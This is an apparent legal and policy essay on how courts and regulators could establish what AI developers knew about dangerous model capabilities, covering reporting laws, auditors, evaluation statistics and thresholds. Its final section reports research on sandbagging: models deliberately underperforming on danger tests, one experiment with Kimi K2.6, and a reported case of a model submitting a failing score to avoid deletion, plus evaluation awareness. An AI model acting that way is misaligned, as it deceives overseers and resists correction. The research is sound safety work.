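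SB 315 uses the same words as the FRONTIER Act for when the 72 hours begin, but its list of incidents is narrower. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack would not have qualified on that ground, because the agents damaged a company's security but injured nobody.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing their own rules on these subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the Act's targets. States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, so negligence suits and claims like California's under its Unfair Competition Law would probably survive.

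The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a developer that breaks its obligations "intentionally or negligently". The Commission can therefore punish careless testing without proving that the developer knew its model was dangerous. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Act's original timetable allowed such fines from August 2026.

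Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice from 2025 agree to use elicitation methods that reduce the risk of missing an ability, including one that the model is hiding. They also agree to match the elicitation that people likely to misuse the model could manage. If attackers could realistically spend a week improving their prompts, a developer that stopped after an afternoon would fall short of the code. Outsiders may still disagree about what attackers can do, but that question is more definite than whether the developer took "reasonable care".

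### Protecting people who report problems

A test result is of little use to a court or regulator if staff are afraid to write it down. SB 315 forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. A large developer must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company, update them every month on its response, and pass the reports to its officers and directors at least quarterly. It need not pass a report to an officer or director accused in it.

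The quarterly reports could settle disputes such as whether Sam Altman saw the warnings that Florida says OpenAI suppressed, because there should be a record of the company passing them to its leaders. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it does not protect employees from retaliation for reporting them.

Companies also worry about what happens to a candid report after they file it. Illinois exempts incident reports, unredacted audits and the auditors' notes from freedom-of-information requests. The FRONTIER Act would similarly exempt verification reports. These exemptions keep the documents from journalists and competitors, but they do not prevent an attorney general from using them in court or a plaintiff from asking a judge to make the company produce its own copy.

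A legislature could go further and keep the reports out of court. Congress did this in 2022 for companies that run critical infrastructure and have to report cyberattacks. Nobody can use those reports as evidence in a trial, but the company's other records of the attack don't have this protection. A similar rule for AI would keep a developer's report from the families in the hypothetical but still let them demand the 77% score and the emails about it.

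If the law kept developers' reports out of court, victims would still have to reconstruct what a developer knew from its emails, which the reports were supposed to make unnecessary. Legislators cannot fully protect developers who report candidly and also give victims a reliable record to use against them. As a compromise, they could let the government use the reports to enforce the testing rules but keep them out of suits for damages. That would suit a country that trusted its regulators to act, but it would leave victims worse off wherever the regulators did nothing.

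Reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations would harm victims less, because it would affect only what those companies owe the government. The US Environmental Protection Agency already does this for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. The FRONTIER Act and SB 315 set maximum penalties but do not guarantee this reduction. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties might also encourage reporting, since a company that noticed it had missed a deadline would owe more for every day it stayed silent. But they might also lead a company that was already months late to keep quiet and hope nobody found out. A guaranteed reduction would give that company a better reason to come forward. It should not apply to lying, or a developer could mislead the public until an investigation seemed likely and then confess to reduce its penalty.

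### A shield for the largest disasters

The Illinois General Assembly also had a bill before it that offered much broader protection. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, the developer would have to publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a transparency report with the model. It would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

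Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill, while Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates, because a reckless developer could still be liable. But victims of the largest disasters could no longer rely on negligence or strict liability, and would have to prove recklessness, which means proving what the developer's staff were aware of. It is hard to see why a developer should have more protection after killing a hundred people than after killing four. The families of the four people in the hypothetical could still sue for ordinary negligence, because too few people had died for the shield to apply.

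The bill would also excuse a developer from publishing a protocol or report if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in abilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The developer might therefore keep its immunity without testing the new model, even though testing might have revealed a difference.

Defenders of safe harbours can reply that a company will share more about its tests if it does not fear ruin, and that a shield can reward careful work. This argument better supports a narrower shield, such as one that applies only if a licensed verifier has examined the model's tests and found them adequate. SB 315, which Illinois did enact, gives developers no immunity. It expressly leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so a company can comply with it and still face a negligence suit.

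### Minimum tests and lenient auditors

Companies might run only the tests that the law requires. A developer that filed every document on time could then tell a jury that it obeyed the rules, even if its staff knew of a better test. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have a good reply, since a verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate as well as whether it had kept its promises. The Under Secretary would also have to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year. The annual audit gives less protection against this problem, because a developer could pass it by following a weak framework.

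Some developers might escape the stricter rules. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion on AI and avoid verification because it had no revenue yet. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. King would classify a developer as "very large" based on either revenue or spending, and would let officials lower the computing threshold or use test results to decide which models the law covers.

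Auditors might be lenient under the FRONTIER Act, SB 315 or Anthropic's draft, because in all three the developer would choose and pay the auditor. SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act forbid auditors to have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because ordinary audit firms may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence.

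King expects competition to help, because no developer would want a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. But a slow verifier may be a thorough one, and a developer in a hurry might prefer a quicker one. The threat of losing its licence is a stronger check on a verifier. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. That gives a verifier a strong reason to put its doubts in writing, and a court would later want that record as evidence.

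The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to check a verifier's findings. Private lawsuits would put much less pressure on verifiers, because the bill makes them immune from claims over catastrophes unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might accept the work without some immunity, but that immunity would make the honesty of the system depend heavily on whether the Commerce Department was willing to take away a verifier's licence. If it did, the department would have few other verifiers to choose from.

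## How much a noisy score and a disputed threshold can prove

Whatever the law requires, someone has to decide what an unclear score means. California would treat some of OpenAI's results as evidence that the company knew of a danger, while developers reply that an honest person could read such results either way. Who is right about a particular score depends partly on arithmetic.

### Twenty-seven tasks out of fifty

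Suppose a developer's safety framework calls for extra safeguards if a model can solve more than 60% of hacking tasks of a certain kind. The developer tests a model on 50 such tasks, and the model solves 27, or 54%. The developer uses these 50 tasks to estimate the model's true rate, meaning the share of all such tasks that the model would solve.

A different 50 tasks would probably have given a slightly different score. Statisticians call this sampling error and often express it as a 95% confidence interval. For a score *p* on *n* independent tasks, the interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is 54% plus or minus 14 points, or about 40% to 68%. If the developer repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the model's true success rate. The 60% threshold is well inside this interval, so the score doesn't establish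 whether the true rate is above or below the threshold. The same would be true if the model had passed any number of tasks from 24 to 36.

A lawyer would rather know the probability that the model is over the threshold, which the interval does not give. To calculate it, an expert needs a prior, an estimate of how likely each possible true rate was before the test. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and so gives a 40% chance that the model is over the 60% threshold. Combining this prior with 27 successes and 23 failures gives a beta distribution with parameters 28 and 24. About 19% of that distribution lies above 60%, so the test results lower the chance that the model is over the threshold from 40% to about 19%.

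If the developer spends another week on elicitation and the model then solves 32 of the 50 tasks, the same calculation gives about a 70% chance that the model is above the threshold. With five fewer successes, it was probably below.

Few people who build AI models would start from a uniform prior, because they have seen how earlier models performed. One developer might expect a true rate of about 40%, because the previous version managed that and the new one is only slightly larger. Another might expect 70%, because its staff have spent weeks watching the new model break into practice networks. In the table, each of these expectations counts as much as the results of 20 tasks.

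| Expectation before the test | Chance of being over 60%, before testing | After 27 of 50 | After 32 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 40% | 19% | 70% |
| About 40% | 4% | 5% | 32% |
| About 70% | 84% | 41% | 84% |

### What each figure could prove

In ordinary speech, 19% is not a high probability, so a developer that had only the first result and reasoned from a uniform prior did not know that its model was over the threshold. It could not have been wilfully blind either, because wilful blindness also requires believing that the fact is highly probable.

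Releasing a model with a 19% chance of being over the threshold could be reckless, because that is a large chance of a severe danger to accept. But the prosecutor would have to prove that the developer was aware of a risk of harm as well as a risk that the model had the ability. If a model over the threshold had a 5% chance of enabling a serious attack in its first year, the added risk from this release would be about 1% (19% of 5%). Whether that risk was substantial would depend on how bad the attack might be, and whether it was justified would depend on what the developer could have done to avoid it.

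The *Model Penal Code* gives no figure for a "high probability." At 70%, a jury could find that the developer was aware of one, but it could also reasonably decide that a 30% chance of being wrong is too high.

A plaintiff in a civil suit has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. If her claim requires knowledge, she has to prove that the developer's staff were aware of a high probability that the model was over the threshold. The 70% figure is the chance that the model was over the threshold, which is a separate question from whether the staff were aware of that risk. An email from one of them could make their awareness almost certain or very doubtful, whatever the score was.

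The staff must also have made the judgement themselves. If an expert witness is the first person to work out the 70%, she has shown what a competent developer could have worked out, which is constructive knowledge. The same is true if nobody did the extra week of elicitation until after the attack.

The prior could decide a case. A developer that expected a success rate of 70% should still have thought, after seeing 27 successes, that there was a 41% chance the model was over the threshold. A developer that expected 40% could see 32 successes and still think the model was probably below it. Actual knowledge depends on what the staff expected, and constructive knowledge on what they had good reason to expect. Each side's expert would be tempted to choose a prior after the event that helped their side, so messages that staff wrote before the test would be especially valuable evidence.

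### Tasks that resemble each other

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, which they rarely are. A model that can exploit one kind of flaw in a web application will probably also solve the next four tasks about the same flaw. If the 50 tasks came in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a group, they would carry about as much information as 17 independent tasks, and the interval would widen to roughly 30% to 78%. A developer that ignored the groups would be too confident after either result. With a uniform prior, the chance of being over the threshold would be nearly 30% rather than 19% after the first result, and about 60% rather than 70% after the second.

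Running the same tasks again reveals little about how an AI agent would do on new ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent using GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third, so further attempts would mainly reveal more about the remaining third.

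METR's measurements help show how large these errors are in practice because it publishes its methods in unusual detail. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. METR (2026) explained in March that it used about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. To calculate confidence intervals, it resamples families, then tasks, then attempts. The choice of tasks alone often leaves a model's time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

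A few tasks can change a model's score a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of almost 12 hours on all the tasks, but 7 hours and 11 minutes on the ones METR had kept private. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of public AI research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR thought the high scores were probably legitimate. If a law had set a threshold of ten hours, Opus 4.6 would have been over it on one reasonable choice of tasks and under it on another.

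The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its human testers fall within about three times the task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the growth rate of time horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A plaintiff could therefore prove much more easily that a company knew its models were improving quickly than that it knew one of them had passed a particular threshold.

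### How much better elicitation helps

The jump from 27 to 32 is invented. Real jumps vary a lot, and refusals can make a large difference. On OpenAI's biology questions, Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as failures and 90% if they all counted as successes. A version of the model trained not to refuse would probably have scored somewhere in between, since it might have got some of those questions wrong. Removing refusals could therefore have raised the score by up to 27 points, possibly past the 80% threshold.

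Changing the scaffold, the program testers usually use to give a model tools and let it work in steps, may matter less. A commenter on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* wrote that METR had compared its own scaffolds with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and found no significant differences. This claim is second-hand, and when scores are this noisy, a real difference of several points could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

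Repeated attempts are another form of elicitation. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt would pass 81% of the time. That pass rate is a fair measure of the danger if an attacker can try 16 times without anyone noticing, but it exaggerates the danger if the first failure would set off an alarm.

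A developer can also overestimate a model's ability. If it tries five sets of prompts and reports only the best score, some of the improvement will be luck. Suppose the model solves a third of the 50 tasks only half the time, as in METR's example of GPT-5. The best of five runs would then beat the average run by two or three tasks even if all the prompts were equally good. METR avoids this by choosing its scaffold on a small set of practice tasks and then measuring the model on a separate, larger set. A defendant faced with a score of 32 out of 50 should ask whether the tester did the same.

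A plaintiff therefore can't assume that the elicitation gap was large. She needs evidence about this model and this test, such as results from a run without refusals or with more attempts. By METR's count, seven of twelve safety frameworks commit the company to evaluations meant to bring out a model's full abilities. A company that made such a commitment and then stopped at the first set of prompts would find it harder to argue that 27 was its best estimate.

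Barnett and Thiergart think developers could sometimes justify a claim that their tests had drawn out enough of a model's abilities when the danger is misuse by people. They suggest giving testers more than attackers will have, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further. If those testers can't get the model to do something, an ordinary user probably can't either. They see no way at present to justify the same claim about what a model might do on its own, where the test has to reach the limit of the model's abilities and the model may be deliberately underperforming.

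### Proxy tasks and abilities that outgrow the tests

Even a perfect measurement of the true rate would not show how well the tasks represent a real attack. Suppose experts believe that 80% of models with a true rate above 60% could carry out a serious attack, and that 20% of models below it could. After the low score, the 19% chance of being over the threshold becomes a 31% chance that the model has the dangerous ability. After the high score, the 70% chance becomes 62%. A weak proxy moves both probabilities closer to 50%, which weakens both the developer's reason to feel safe after the low score and the prosecutor's evidence after the high one.

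Proxies can exaggerate a model's abilities as well as miss them, though critics of developers usually worry about the misses. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. They often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. A benchmark that only checked whether the code worked would have overstated what the agents could do for a real project.

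Test results are less unclear in cybersecurity than in biology. A tester can check automatically whether an exploit gives the attacker control of a machine. OpenAI's biology tests ask a model about laboratory work, but nobody can safely check whether its answers would help a novice grow a pathogen. A high score on a realistic hacking test is therefore better evidence of a dangerous ability than a high score on a set of biology questions.

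Measurement is also becoming harder as models improve, according to METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The update added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. When a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score sets a lower limit on its capability but no upper limit. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals almost five months of progress, so a developer could mistake a model for one from the previous generation.

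Some of METR's new tasks require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer could fairly cite such results to argue that a high score on tasks with checkable answers does not prove that a model can plan and run a long attack, where much of the work is deciding what to try next. The argument will weaken if models improve at judgement as they have at coding, so a developer that relied on it would need to keep testing.

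### Thresholds that mean different things

Sometimes people agree on a model's abilities but disagree on whether they meet the threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that developers define the danger in biology differently. OpenAI's High threshold covers helping a novice create a known threat. Anthropic's nearest equivalent covers significantly helping people with basic technical training both to make or obtain a weapon and to deploy it. Google DeepMind's refers to extra expected harm "at severe scale". A model that could help a novice grow a pathogen, but not spread it, would meet OpenAI's definition and might not meet the other two. One company could therefore breach its framework while another complied with its own, even if their models had the same test result.

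A November 2026 dispute about Anthropic shows that people can also apply the same definition differently. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met if the company observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. No model has to do anything harmful. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

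METR had been studying the same question inside Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in that study, read its public report and argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She said that this was her personal opinion and that she had not seen the unredacted report.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, for the stated purpose of keeping it from competitors. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A court could order Anthropic to produce the redacted material, but judges would face the same uncertainty. The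 phrase "may imminently meet" would still help a plaintiff, because it shows that Anthropic had considered this threshold and thought it was close to meeting it.

### "We cannot rule it out"

When a result is this unclear, developers increasingly use precautionary classification. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards. But Opus 4 had done clearly better on key evaluations than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the company could no longer rule out the need for them. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, gave the legal defence in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

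A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal if Anthropic had to defend itself against a charge of knowingly releasing a model that had reached ASL-3.

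OpenAI's biology ratings changed more gradually. Early in 2025 it reported that its deep research model, before safeguards, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. In June it described how it was preparing for models at the High level, and that summer it began treating new models as High, including GPT-5. A plaintiff could use this sequence to show that OpenAI's staff had expected this ability for months. That is evidence about what they believed before they saw GPT-5's test results, but it would not prove that they thought GPT-5 had the ability.

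Astra's cybersecurity rating was also uncertain at first. In August, OpenAI announced, based on a few days of tests, that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI did not give a firm rating until 1 September, so a news report that it "rated Astra Critical in August" would be wrong.

Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. Having seen the answers can't explain those discoveries, because none had been published. Together with the attacks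 that OpenAI's experts watched Astra build, the discoveries are much stronger evidence than a few more points on a benchmark.

What "We cannot rule it out" means depends on how sure a company wants to be before it rules something out. A company that requires 95% confidence to rule out an ability will use these words whether it puts the chance that the model has the ability at 6% or 70%. In the example of the 50 hacking tasks, an honest developer could say it after either result. A company that uses these words therefore admits that it knew of a risk, but not that it thought the probability was high.

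A company may delay an expensive product over a danger it considers unlikely if the harm would be severe, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that a company would not do this for a minor fault unless it thought the fault was likely. When the danger is severe, a costly precaution shows only that the developer thought the probability and severity together justified the expense. A jury would need other evidence to determine how likely the developer thought the harm was.

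The company's later conduct might be more revealing. OpenAI kept testing until it could replace "cannot rule out" with a definite answer. If a developer announced that it could not rule out an ability, added safeguards and then never tested for that ability again, a jury might wonder whether the developer preferred not to know. Even so, proving wilful blindness would require showing that the developer had thought it highly probable that the model had the ability.

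### *Matrixx* and statistical significance

A developer might argue that an unclear result has no legal weight until it is statistically significant. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). About 70% of Matrixx's sales came from Zicam, a nasal cold remedy. Doctors and customers had told the company that some users had lost their sense of smell. Matrixx told investors that business was growing strongly and, when the reports reached the press, called them "completely unfounded and misleading". The share price fell sharply after a television programme covered the problem, and investors sued.

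Matrixx argued that the reports could not have been important to investors because there were too few to show a statistically significant increase in the risk. The justices unanimously disagreed, reasoning that doctors and drug regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might too. They added that a few reports of harm are not enough by themselves. Courts have to look at the source, content and context of the reports, and here several came from medical specialists and concerned the company's main product.

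The Court also rejected statistical significance as a test of the company's state of mind. Because it was reviewing a request to dismiss the case, it took the investors' allegations as true. They alleged that Matrixx was worried enough to hire a consultant and to stop a researcher from using its name in a presentation about patients who had lost their sense of smell. They said it then issued a press release suggesting that studies had shown Zicam did not cause this loss, although it had done no such studies. The justices thought Matrixx was at least as likely to have kept quiet because it understood what the news would do to its share price as because it innocently considered the reports meaningless.

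By the same reasoning, a developer whose model scored 27 out of 50 could not withhold the score from investors merely because it was not significantly above 60%. The developer also could not claim that its tests had shown the model to be safe, since the score was not significantly below 60% either. If its experts were worried and the model accounted for most of its revenue, withholding the result would be risky.

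But under *Matrixx*, having weak evidence of a danger is not the same as knowing of the danger. The investors had to prove that the company deliberately or recklessly misled them about the reports, not that it knew Zicam destroyed people's sense of smell. Similarly, a developer can know that it has an alarming test result without knowing whether its model is dangerous. The ruling is therefore a better precedent for the states' accusations of deceit than for a charge of knowingly releasing a dangerous model.

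### What would settle the dispute

More tasks would reduce the sampling error. If the model kept solving 54% of tasks, the test would need about 265 independent tasks for a 95% interval to exclude the 60% threshold. METR (2026) reported in January that its estimates for recent models became significantly tighter when it enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. But long tasks are expensive, because a skilled person has to spend a day or more on each one to find out how hard it is.

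Even thousands of tasks would not show whether the test was a good proxy or the elicitation good enough. A demonstration is often better evidence of both than a score. In cybersecurity, testers can ask a model to attack a real, well-defended system in a controlled setting, as OpenAI's experts did with Astra. One working attack rules out the claim that the model can only solve puzzles, though it does not prove that the model can break into "many" such systems, as OpenAI's threshold requires. In biology, the closest equivalent is a study in which novices try safe laboratory tasks with and without the model. If a developer has done neither, it is hard to prove what it knew from a score close to the threshold.

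Legislators could also decide in advance who has to prove what. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under this practice, which comes from industries such as nuclear power, a system is presumed unsafe unless the argument is convincing. A score of 27 out of 50 would then count against the developer, because it does not show that the model is below the threshold. In the example the paper sketches, the developer also has to leave a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding, so that a week of better elicitation would not overturn the conclusion.

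Critics say safety cases give false assurance, and there is little empirical evidence on how well these cases work. A safety case would also not prove what the developer knew. It would make the developer responsible for failing to resolve the uncertainty, which is closer to negligence.

In cases that do depend on what a developer knew, written probability estimates would help most. Before the test, the people responsible would record how likely they thought it was that the model had the ability, and what probability would lead them to add safeguards. Afterwards, they would record a new estimate and their reasons. A court would then not have to guess whether "we cannot rule it out" meant 8% or 60%. The estimates could still be wrong, and a company might keep them artificially low, but a pattern of low estimates followed by dangerous models would itself be evidence. A developer's lawyers may,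 however, object to recording these estimates.

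## Low scores when the model or its tester may be holding back

The arithmetic for 27 hacking tasks out of 50 depends on the assumptions that the model was trying its best and that the tester wanted to know the answer. If either is false, a low score is weaker evidence that the model is safe. Developers know that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, because some of their own staff have helped to study sandbagging. So a plaintiff's lawyer will ask whether a low score still excuses the developer.

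### What a low score is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The model then scores low on a test on which 90% of incapable models and 10% of capable ones score low. Among 100 models of each kind, 90 incapable models and 10 capable ones would score low, so the chance that this model is capable falls from 50% to 10%.

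Suppose that 30% of capable models always sandbag on such a test. Of the 100 capable models, 30 score low on purpose and 7 of the other 70 score low anyway. Capable models then make up 37 of the 127 low scorers, or about 29%. The test was still worth running, but a developer that ignored sandbagging would estimate the chance that a low-scoring model is capable at about a third of its true value.

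| Share of capable models that sandbag | Chance that a low scorer is capable |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 30% | 29% |
| All | 53% |

If every capable model sandbagged, a low score would be almost no evidence either way, and the developer's estimate would stay near the 50% it started with. Actual knowledge and wilful blindness both require the developer to believe that the model is very probably dangerous, and a general worry about sandbagging cannot justify that belief. The belief would have to come from other evidence, such as staff watching the model do similar work in ordinary use.

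Recklessness is a more serious problem for the developer, because someone who accepts a 29% chance of such an ability may be consciously taking a substantial risk. But nobody has measured the 30%, and the developer could say it honestly believed the figure was close to zero. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, falls between these positions. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", but lists among the limits of its assessment that they might have stronger ones than Anthropic believes. The first statement helps Anthropic against a charge that it knew of such abilities, but a prosecutor would quote the second to argue that it was reckless.

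### How well testers detect sandbagging

A developer that could recognise a sandbagging model would not have to guess at the 30%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a skilled team could do this. Most of the paper's researchers worked at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One group prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second group, of three or four people, had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests.

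In the first phase, the second group had 160 hours of work between them. They read the models' answers, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, catching one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three of the others. They missed the other underperformer, Cedar, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules of the game rewarded confidence, so they may have exaggerated theirs. Still, they were capable people looking for exactly this problem, and a developer's staff could make the same mistake in good faith.

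In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. They caught Cedar this time but became unsure about the underperformer they had caught before. They still flagged two of the three benign models. They had done better in an earlier trial with five simpler models, where they caught one of two underperformers and flagged none of the other three.

Taylor and colleagues do not offer general detection rates, because they had only ten models and one team. Catching one sandbagging model out of two is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 1% and 99%, so an expert who told a jury that these methods catch half of all sandbagging models would be misusing the study. In the first phase, the team also flagged a larger share of the benign models than of the underperformers. A prosecutor might treat a memo in which a tester flagged a model as a possible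 sandbagger as proof that the company knew, but if the tester used similar methods, the memo would prove very little.

The team had more success at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question restored full scores in both underperformers. The team ran out of time to try this on the second one during the game, but later analysis found that its score on a set of hacking puzzles rose by about 35 points. The training also improved some of the benign models, one by 10 points, so a higher score after training is not a reliable sign of sandbagging. That limitation matters less to a developer deciding on safeguards, who needs to know what the model can do rather than why it did badly before.

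Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way for now. If the training worked on nine out of ten sandbagging models and did not help incapable ones, a low score afterwards would leave about a 12% chance that the model was capable, instead of 29%. The training may work less well outside the laboratory, because the researchers built the underperformance into these models themselves. They warn that a model that sandbags without being made to might be harder to fix.

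A plaintiff in a negligence case could cite the recommendation as a specific precaution. It has been public since December 2025, it needs only one worked answer per test, and one of its authors worked at Anthropic. The developer could reply that no agreed standard required it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) describes practices that the institute still hopes to establish with the industry and that might later inform formal standards.

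### A statistical test for outsiders

Regulators and plaintiffs may have only a list of scores. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) designed a test for that situation in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*. In their mathematical model, an AI agent answers 50 questions, and each answer gets a danger score from 0 to 90. If the total reaches a limit, the developer withdraws the agent. Otherwise, the agent is free to act as it likes. They calculated how an agent that understood these rules and had the goal of staying free would behave, and compared this with the behavior of an agent that was simply incapable.

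The test is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed scores if the agent is incapable divided by their probability if it is sandbagging. The further the ratio is above 1, the stronger the evidence that the agent is incapable rather than sandbagging. An expert could multiply the ratio by the prior odds, much as in the example of the low score.

Dyer and colleagues tried the test on 10,000 simulated sequences of scores for each kind of agent. It separated the two kinds almost perfectly when the limit was lenient, but could become almost useless at the strictest limit, which allowed only one extremely dangerous answer in 50. Developers and regulators will want strict limits for the worst dangers. The simulations also involved no real AI model, and the test depends on knowing in advance how a sandbagging agent and an incapable one would each behave, so no court should rely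 on it yet.

### The Kimi K2.6 experiment

A tester can ask a real model the same questions, describe them differently each time, and compare the results. In *Propensities Please* (October 2026), Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues gave a set of ordinary data-analysis questions to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In one version, they put a note before each question describing it as part of a test for dangerous abilities and warning that a high score would lead developers to modify the model.

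Kimi K2.6 held back on 43% of the questions with the note and on none of those without it. The researchers then trained it on invented documents that described the test and its consequences as real. Afterwards it held back on 96% of the questions with the note, and still on none of the others. Ordinary mistakes explain little of this result, because the researchers counted a question only if the model had answered it correctly without the note and a second AI model, reading the transcript, judged the wrong answer deliberate.

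But the researchers had told Kimi K2.6 to underperform on dangerous-capability tests and not to reveal it. They had first tested 13 downloadable models to see whether any behaved well only because they thought somebody was watching, and none reliably did so without instructions. The experiment shows that a model with a reason to hold back can do it very selectively. It doesn't estimate how many models have such a reason, which is what the 30% in the example stands for.

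There is some evidence of sandbagging without such an instruction. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. This case makes it harder for a developer to call sandbagging purely theoretical, but it doesn't show how often sandbagging happens.

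A developer could run the same comparison on its own model, without telling the model to underperform. If the model did much worse on the labelled questions, the developer would have good reason to distrust the model's low scores on real danger tests, and would struggle to claim later that it had believed them. The method suits general skills such as data analysis or programming. It is less useful in biology, where a question about growing a pathogen sounds dangerous with or without a label.

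### Models that suspect a test

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell which tests are about danger, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November. The company examined the model's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

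The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating the direction or size of the change in the model's choices, which a court would need to know. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better and so seem safer than it is, or it may try harder and so seem more capable than it usually is. The 43% figure supports neither conclusion. It also comes from audits of how the model chooses to behave, not from tests of what it can do, so a plaintiff cannot use it to prove that a low capability score was false.

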